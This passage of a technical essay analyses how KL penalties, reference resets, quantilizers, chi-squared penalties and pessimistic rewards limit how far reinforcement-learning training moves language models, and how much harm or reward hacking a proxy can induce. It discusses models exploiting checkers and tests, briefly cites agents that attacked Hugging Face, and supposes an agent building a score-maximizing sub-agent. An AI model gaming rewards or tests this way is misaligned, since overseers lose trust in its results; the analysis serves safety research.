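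Other recipes move the reference or vary the penalty for more specific reasons. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards short reasoning, and its moving reference keeps the model from suddenly learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason. *REVA-PO* (2026), a method for writing chest X-ray reports, gives each reply its own penalty coefficient and uses validation results to decide when to reset the reference. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength of the penalty by domain, because a weak penalty or none can give better results in domains such as mathematics.

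| Recipe | Date | KL coefficient | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | January 2025 | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | No penalty | None |
| *Magistral* | June 2025 | No penalty | None |
| *UloRL* | July 2025 | No penalty | None |
| *Scaling Up RL* | July 2025 | Above zero | Replaced periodically |
| *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* | October 2025 | Above zero | Replaced periodically |
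| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | No penalty | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies by domain, sometimes zero | Needed only where there is a penalty |
| *Aryabhata 2* | May 2026 | No penalty | None |
| *DeepTool* | May 2026 | 0 | No effect |
| *REVA-PO* | July 2026 | Varies by reply | Reset according to validation |

The table has no column for measured KL because the teams that mention divergence when explaining these choices call it "significant" or "substantial" without giving a value in nats.

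Summaries of these recipes can mislead. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a KL term in DAPO's objective, although DAPO does not use one. It also lists a KL penalty in the Kimi models' training, but *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) groups the Kimi objectives with methods that keep a policy close to its most recent version. A KL penalty therefore does not necessarily keep a model close to its starting point.

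### What a reset reference limits

Suppose a developer keeps each stretch of training within 1 nat of its reference, then resets the reference to the latest policy. The original model causes a disaster once in a billion episodes. By the event bound, the first stretch can raise that probability to 5.9%, and the second can raise it to 58%. The third can raise it to 100% with only 0.54 nats. The three logged distances would add up to 2.5 nats, but the final policy would be 20.7 nats from the original model.

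The distances don't add up because each one is an average over a different policy's behaviour. The first stretch makes the disaster 59 million times as likely, but this increase gets little weight in the average because the disaster happens in only 5.9% of episodes. By the end, the policy causes the disaster every time, so the increase gets full weight.

When a run penalizes distance from the reference instead of capping it, resetting the reference is in theory equivalent to weakening the penalty. Training to full convergence 26 times at a coefficient of 0.001, with a reset after each, gives the same result as a single run at about 0.00004. For rewards between 0 and 1, this raises the guaranteed ceiling on distance from the original model from 1,000 nats to 26,000, though neither ceiling would restrain a real run much.

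Resets are meant to allow this movement. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* argues that a strong penalty towards a fixed model limits improvement, while a weak one lets the policy lose correct answers that the original model could produce. It proves that periodically resetting the reference can let the policy keep those answers and still reach the highest reward, provided that training solves the problem between resets accurately enough. This is useful if the reward is right, but a distance limit is supposed to stop the policy from reaching the maximum of a flawed proxy.

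Resetting the reference policy would be safer if people first checked the proxy on the new reference's outputs. If the proxy were accurate there, the argument for staying close would apply to the new reference. The check can show this only if it measures something closer to the true reward than the training score does.

Training in several stages also changes the reference. Before the main reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, the developers fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples. They made these by sampling reasoning from R1-Zero, keeping samples with correct answers and a readable format, and having another model polish them. The starting policy had therefore already learned from the output of a heavily optimized one. Another round of supervised training and a second round of reinforcement learning followed. Closeness to the reference in that last round is weak evidence of closeness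 to the original model, and even weaker evidence of closeness to human behaviour.

### How far training moves a model without a penalty

A model trained without a KL penalty does not necessarily move as far from its reference as it can. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning on correct examples from other sources. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had moved less in KL and forgotten much less of their earlier abilities than the fine-tuned models.

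They studied the causes in a small image network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, where any output digit of the right parity counted as correct. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about another task, regardless of training method, compared with 71% for the language models. These fits use the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, whereas the bounds on harm use the reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. In the image task, the reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well, explaining 93% of the variation.

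Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to find out which feature of reinforcement learning keeps the model close to its reference. Training only on the model's own correct answers gave results similar to ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers but took all its examples from elsewhere resembled supervised fine-tuning. Sampling from the model itself therefore kept it close. In the image task, reinforcement learning still did not find the closest solution. The network forgot even less when the researchers trained it on labels calculated to move it least.

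Their theorem explains why training tends to find nearby solutions. With a pass-or-fail reward, an update amounts to discarding the failed replies and fitting the policy to the rest. If a policy succeeds with probability $s$, discarding its failures gives the closest policy that always succeeds, at a distance of $\ln(1/s)$. Repeating the two steps leads to the closest successful policy that the model can represent, but the theorem assumes conditions on the set of representable policies that neural networks generally do not meet.

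Even the closest policy that succeeds can be far from the reference. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the closest policy that always solves it is 13.8 nats away. But some large gains require little movement. R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The event bound, with a correct answer as the event, shows that this gain requires an average distance of at least 0.96 nats. If the policy moved hundreds of nats, most of that distance came from other changes, such as longer replies and a new style of reasoning. A distance of just 0.01 nats per token would add up to 205 nats over a reply of 20,480 tokens, the maximum length that DAPO allowed.

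So Mistral's remark about substantial divergence is compatible with the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues, because they compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, not with a fixed safe distance. They plot KL values but give no typical distance in nats in the text. They also say they do not know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, and that they did not study training on samples from slightly outdated policies. Magistral's training uses such samples, because its system replaces the model's weights while the model is still writing replies.

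Evidence is mixed on how much training without the penalty harms a model's other abilities. Mistral reports that text-only training without it preserved or improved image understanding, instruction following and function calling. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles both images and text with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, the model did better on a visual mathematics benchmark for most of training, but its reasoning gradually got worse as it moved away from the reference. With the penalty, it reasoned less well but consistently scored higher on general benchmarks.

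### Is reward hacking worse without a penalty?

When the proxy is a learned reward model, small controlled experiments suggest that penalizing distance from the reference helps. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model test, the policy's true reward ended far below the reference's without a penalty and slightly above it with the best KL penalty. DeepSeek's experience shows that a weak penalty is not enough. In the last round of R1's training, the developers used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking.

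Resetting the reference is not necessarily worse than keeping it fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports summarization runs with a 1-billion-parameter model in which resets beat both a gradually weakened penalty and a penalty that was weaker from the start. In runs of 1,500 steps, waiting longer between resets gave a higher gold reward for the distance moved. This comparison covers short summaries and one small model, so it doesn't show what dozens of resets do to an agent.

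No published experiment appears to have compared how often the same model cheats when trained on rewards from a checker with and without a KL penalty. *Olmo 3* states that removing the penalty does not lead to overoptimization, but this is the developers' observation about their own training. APO's comparison is controlled, but it measures ability rather than cheating. A suitable experiment would train a coding model at several penalty strengths and compare its pass rates on visible and hidden tests.

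In theory, a penalty should help little here. A proper solution and a successful exploit earn the same pass-or-fail score, so the optimal policy has the same ratio of proper solutions to exploits as the reference at every penalty strength. The table shows this for the earlier example, in which 1% of the reference's outputs are proper solutions and 0.1% are exploits.

| KL coefficient | Proper solutions | Exploits |
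|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 5.7% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 9.1% |

A stronger penalty reduces exploits and proper solutions at the same rate, so a developer who wants capable models has little reason to use one unless an exploit does damage beyond the wasted answer. Real training can also change the ratio of exploits to proper solutions, for example if exploits are easier to learn, and the formula doesn't show whether a penalty would slow that change.

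Language mixing, a visible kind of drift, appeared both with and without a penalty. R1-Zero, which had a weak penalty and a moving reference, sometimes mixed languages within one chain of reasoning. Mistral saw English, Chinese and Russian words mixed in early experiments. Both developers responded by adding a reward for using one language. The two cases differ in too many ways to show whether the penalty had any effect, but they suggest that developers correct unwanted drift by changing the reward once they notice it.

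### What outsiders can find out

To apply the event bound to a deployed model, an outsider needs the model's total divergence from a reference over a whole episode and the probability of the harmful event under that reference. A published coefficient doesn't determine the divergence, which also depends on the reward, the length of training and every reset. No developer appears to have published this divergence in a system card, the document describing a new model's abilities and safety tests. Developers of closed models often describe training in too little detail for outsiders to estimate it. The DAPO team complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key details of how they trained their reasoning models.

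Outsiders therefore can't apply the bounds to these models, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders don't know whether such a model is 5 or 5,000 nats from its reference, or which of several training stages to measure from.

Developers who train without a penalty could still measure the distance. They could save the original model, sample complete replies or agent episodes from the trained one, and average the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the original's. They could do this after training, so the original model need not take up memory during the run. Anyone else could do the same if the developer has released both sets of weights. The estimate would cover only the kinds of prompts and tasks sampled, and it could easily miss a rare reply that had become thousands of times more likely.

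## Which other constraints cap the loss more tightly?

A developer can limit distance from the reference policy using measures other than KL. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks everything the reference policy might do by proxy reward and then samples at random from the top fraction $f$. With $f=0.1$, it acts like the reference policy restricted to the best-scoring tenth of its behaviour. It is identical to the reference policy at $f=1$ and approaches a policy that always picks the highest-scoring option as $f$ approaches zero.

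### How a quantilizer limits harm

Let $h(y)$ be the harm done by option $y$. Options in the top fraction become $1/f$ times as likely as under the reference and all others drop to zero, so $\pi_f(y)\le\pi_0(y)/f$ for every $y$. If harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by $h(y)$ and adding up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}[h]=\sum_y\pi_f(y)\,h(y)\le\frac1f\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,h(y)=\frac1f\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[h]$$

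Expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the reference's for $f=0.1$ and 100 times for $f=0.01$, however bad the proxy is. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quantilizing is also optimal among strategies with this guarantee. All the harm might lie in a single option, so a policy with the guarantee can't make any option more than $1/f$ times as likely as under the reference. It gets the most proxy reward by raising the probability of the top-scoring options to that limit.

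The bound depends on the assumption that harm is never negative. Suppose half of the reference's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 points and half do 10 points of hidden damage, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the proxy ranks the damaging half higher, a quantilizer with $f=0.5$ loses 10 points every time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calculated how much such benefits weaken the guarantee. Call the true reward minus the proxy reward the hidden reward. If it averages at least $-k$ under the reference and never exceeds $c$, then

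$$\text{true reward}\ge\text{proxy reward}-\frac{k+(1-f)\,c}{f}$$

where both rewards are averages for the quantilizer. With $k=0.01$ and $f=0.1$, the hidden loss is at most 0.1 if there are no hidden benefits, but it can reach 9.1 if a hidden benefit can be as large as 1. If hidden rewards are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. In a forum post, *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), Carey argues that this last case is the apt model for a fully general autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have enormous effects later on. He leaves open whether useful narrower tasks meet Taylor's assumption.

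Carey also tested quantilizers in three games. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, while the true reward penalized every step before the finish. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the true reward counted how long it stayed up and how far it moved. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points. For each game, Carey ranked recordings of human play by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction.

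The quantilizers earned more true reward than policies trained to maximize the proxy in all three games. Compared with plain imitation of all the recordings, the quantilizer with $f=0.01$ was substantially better in Hopper, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games. In theory, pinball should have suited quantilizers best, because it was the only game whose hidden reward had an upper limit. Small samples may partly explain the worse results, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. A network trained this way also only approximates a quantilizer, so the cap on its probability ratios is not guaranteed.

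### Three measures of one policy

A quantilizer with $f=0.001$ makes one reply in a thousand 1,000 times as likely and never gives the rest. Its KL divergence from the reference is $\ln 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is

$$0.001\times(1{,}000-1)^2+0.999\times(0-1)^2=999$$

Suppose that the reference causes a disaster once in a billion episodes. The ratio cap limits the quantilizer to one in a million. Someone who knew only the chi-squared divergence would have to allow for much more. Write $p$ and $q$ for the disaster's probability under the reference and the new policy, and let $\mathbf 1$ be 1 in a disaster and 0 otherwise. The quantity $\pi/\pi_0-1$ averages zero under the reference, so subtracting $p$ from $\mathbf 1$ changes nothing in the following average, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds it:

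$$q-p=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}-1\right)(\mathbf 1-p)\right]\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

With $\chi^2=999$ and $p=10^{-9}$, $q$ can be about 0.001. Someone who knew only the KL divergence would get about 0.37 from the event bound.

Each limit also restricts how much the average proxy reward can rise. The table's third column gives the largest possible rise, in standard deviations, if the reference's scores are normally distributed.

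| Limit | Highest disaster probability | Largest proxy gain | Most disasters expected in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 1,000 | One in a million | 3.37 | 1 |
| Chi-squared of 999 | One in 1,000 | 3.44 | 1,000 |
| KL of 6.9 nats | 0.37 | 3.72 | 365,000 |

The ratio cap allows more than 90% of the proxy gain that the KL limit allows, and it makes the worst case 365,000 times less likely. To keep the probability of the worst case to at most one in a million with a chi-squared limit alone, a designer would have to set the limit at 0.001, which allows a proxy gain of at most 0.03 standard deviations. A KL limit would have to be about 0.000006 nats, which allows a gain of at most 0.003 standard deviations.

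The cap prevents more improvement when the best replies are very rare, because it applies to them too. Lowering $f$ loosens the cap but helps only up to a point, because the guarantee subtracts $k/f$ for hidden harm. If that harm averages 0.001 standard deviations under the reference and there are no hidden benefits, the guaranteed gain in true reward peaks at about 2.7 standard deviations, near $f=0.003$. At $f=0.0001$, the guarantee only rules out losses larger than 6 standard deviations.

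In practice, a designer can draw 10,000 replies and pick one at random from the ten that score highest. This keeps the cap of 1,000 exactly, because each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. Best-of-1,000 has the same cap and needs a tenth of the samples, with an only slightly smaller proxy gain of 3.24 standard deviations.

### Learning from preferences with a chi-squared penalty

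Selecting among samples is expensive at every use, so it would be better to build a tighter limit into training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, do this for a policy that learns from a fixed set of comparisons between the reference's replies. Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, χPO uses

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}+\ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

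This corresponds to penalizing the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence, as defined above.

Chi-squared divergence matters here because it determines how far a reward model's accuracy carries over to another policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the reference. By the same inequality as before, moving to a new policy changes the average error by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A policy that beats the reference on penalized reward has a proxy gain of at least $\beta\chi^2/2$, so its change in true reward is at least

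$$\frac{\beta}{2}\chi^2-\varepsilon\sqrt{\chi^2}\ge-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy can be at most 0.05 points worse than the reference. A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, because a huge error on a very rare reply hardly affects $\varepsilon$ but can largely determine the policy.

The mixed penalty also caps probability ratios. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the best policy makes no reply more than $1+R/\beta$ times as likely as the reference policy does, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.001, the cap is 1,001 under the mixed penalty and about $10^{434}$ under the KL penalty. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand exploit, the KL penalty with $\beta=1$ left the exploit 89% likely. With the same $\beta$, the mixed penalty holds it to 0.8%, and the exploit becomes 89%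 likely only when $\beta$ falls to 0.01.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover. With $n$ comparisons, the shortfall from a chosen rival policy is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{n}}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the rival's divergence from the reference. Matching a rival at 999 therefore takes a thousand times as many comparisons as matching the reference itself. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the largest divergence of any policy the network could represent, which can make it useless.

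Huang and colleagues give an example in which the data may not show which of two rare replies is valuable. The reference policy gives a reliable reply, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of the two rare replies once in 20,000 times. One is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, as are all the remaining replies. About one time in seven, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains neither rare reply, and the reward model may then score the worthless one as if it were the valuable one. If it does, the KL penalty with $\beta=0.01$ produces a policy that almost always gives the worthless reply. With the mixed penalty at the same $\beta$, the policy gives that reply 0.24% of the time and the reliable reply nearly always. A KL coefficient of about 0.1 would also have avoided most of the loss here, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no coefficient works for DPO.

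They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarization data and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

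At DPO's usual setting, one pass with $\beta=0.05$, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings, which helps a designer who can't see the true reward. Its win rate still fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes at $\beta=0.05$. χPO's policies also stayed much closer to the reference in KL at the same $\beta$, so part of the gap between the methods reflects a stronger penalty.

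The theorem makes two demanding assumptions, that the network can represent the best penalized policy and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one reply depend only on the difference between two scores. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, or about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be inconsistent, so that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

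### Pessimism about the proxy

Quantilizers, best-of-n and chi-squared penalties limit distance without changing the proxy's scores. The alternative is to correct the scores. A pessimistic reward does this by replacing each score with the lowest value the evidence supports, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar replies more because they are more uncertain. Capping the proxy's scores is a cruder correction because it applies the same limit to familiar and unfamiliar replies.

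Suppose that a pessimistic reward $\underline r$ is never above the true reward $r$, and that training finds the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest average $\underline r$. Then for every other policy $\pi$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\underline r]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\underline r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\underline r]$$

The trained policy can fall short of a rival by at most the amount that $\underline r$ underestimates the rival's reward. If the rival is the reference policy, that amount is small when people have labelled plenty of its replies. The argument doesn't depend on distance from the reference, so the policy can move any distance towards replies that are certain to be good. However, it forgoes good replies for which there is little evidence.

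The hard part is finding a reward that is never too high. Huang and colleagues describe measuring a language model's uncertainty about rewards as perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism, and they use chi-squared divergence in place of that measurement. Their method therefore achieves a pessimistic effect by limiting distance from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues' 2026 method instead corrects the reward, by training against the worst plausible true reward.

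The most practical approximation is an ensemble that gives each reply the lowest score from several reward models, which let Coste and colleagues use a much weaker KL penalty. But the lowest score isn't a true lower bound. If five models each overrate a certain kind of reply 10% of the time, all five do so together once in 100,000 times if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they share the error because they were trained on the same data.

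Searching over more replies also weakens this protection. If one reply in 100,000 exploits the whole ensemble and outscores every legitimate reply, best-of-60,000 selects such a reply about 45% of the time. The two kinds of constraint work well together because the ensemble makes exploits rarer, and only a limit on distance restricts how much optimization can multiply the frequency of those that remain.

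### Long episodes and repeated use

An ensemble is the easiest of these constraints to apply to a long episode, since scoring a finished transcript with five reward models takes only about five times the compute of scoring it with one. But the scores may not be reliable for a transcript longer than any that people have labelled.

Quantilizing a whole episode is harder. An agent can't act 10,000 times in the real world and keep one result, so it needs a simulator or has to rank plans by their predicted results. A fixed $f$ also yields a smaller gain per step as episodes get longer. If an episode's reward is the sum of 1,000 independent steps, quantilizing whole episodes at $f=0.001$ raises the total by about 106 times the standard deviation of a single step. Quantilizing every step separately raises it by 3,370 times that amount, but the cap on an episode's probability ratio rises from 1,000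 to $1{,}000^{1{,}000}$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a similar model of independent steps and likewise finds that selecting among whole sequences becomes inefficient as they lengthen. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

A language-model agent can cap the ratio more easily by tracking it during the episode. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the ratio is the product of the agent's action ratios. If the agent switches to the reference for the rest of the episode once this product reaches 1,000, no episode can become more than 1,000 times as likely as under the reference, apart from a factor for the single step that crosses the threshold. The agent has to run the reference alongside the policy. On long tasks, it also loses most of the benefit of training, because at 0.01 nats per token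 it would switch after about 690 tokens on average.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL as episodes get longer. Over independent steps, $1+\chi^2$ multiplies, so a divergence of 0.01 per step becomes about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. Chi-squared divergence is also hard to measure. If a policy's only change is to raise the chance of a disaster from one in a billion to one in 1,000, its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. But a sample of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimate would be near zero. χPO avoids this estimate by working directly with the probability ratios of the replies in its dataset, and it clips extreme values. Huang and colleagues leave extending it to general multi-step environments for future work. Laidlaw and colleagues cover such environments with their occupancy-measure penalty, but they can only estimate the divergence.

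How much repeated use weakens a ratio cap depends on the kind of harm. If harms simply add up, a million quantilized episodes do at most $1/f$ times the total harm of a million reference episodes, although that total can still be unacceptable. If the harm comes from a combination of episodes, the caps multiply. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 messages with $f=0.5$, a particular sequence of 20 can become about a million times as likely, so a sequence that the reference would send once in a billion times can be sent about once in 1,000. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing all 20 messages as one plan would keep the cap at 2 but give up most of the gain.

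A ratio cap also limits indirect routes to harm. An agent that only has to reach a passing score might build another agent that maximizes the score. A quantilizer does this at most $1/f$ times as often as its reference, which is reassuring if the reference almost never does. But a quantilizer can also amplify its reference's mistakes by up to the same factor. If the reference is a learned imitator that, in 0.1% of episodes, takes an action the people it copies would never take, a quantilizer with $f=0.001$ can take that action every time. A pessimistic imitator would avoid this problem, if someone could build one for a language model.
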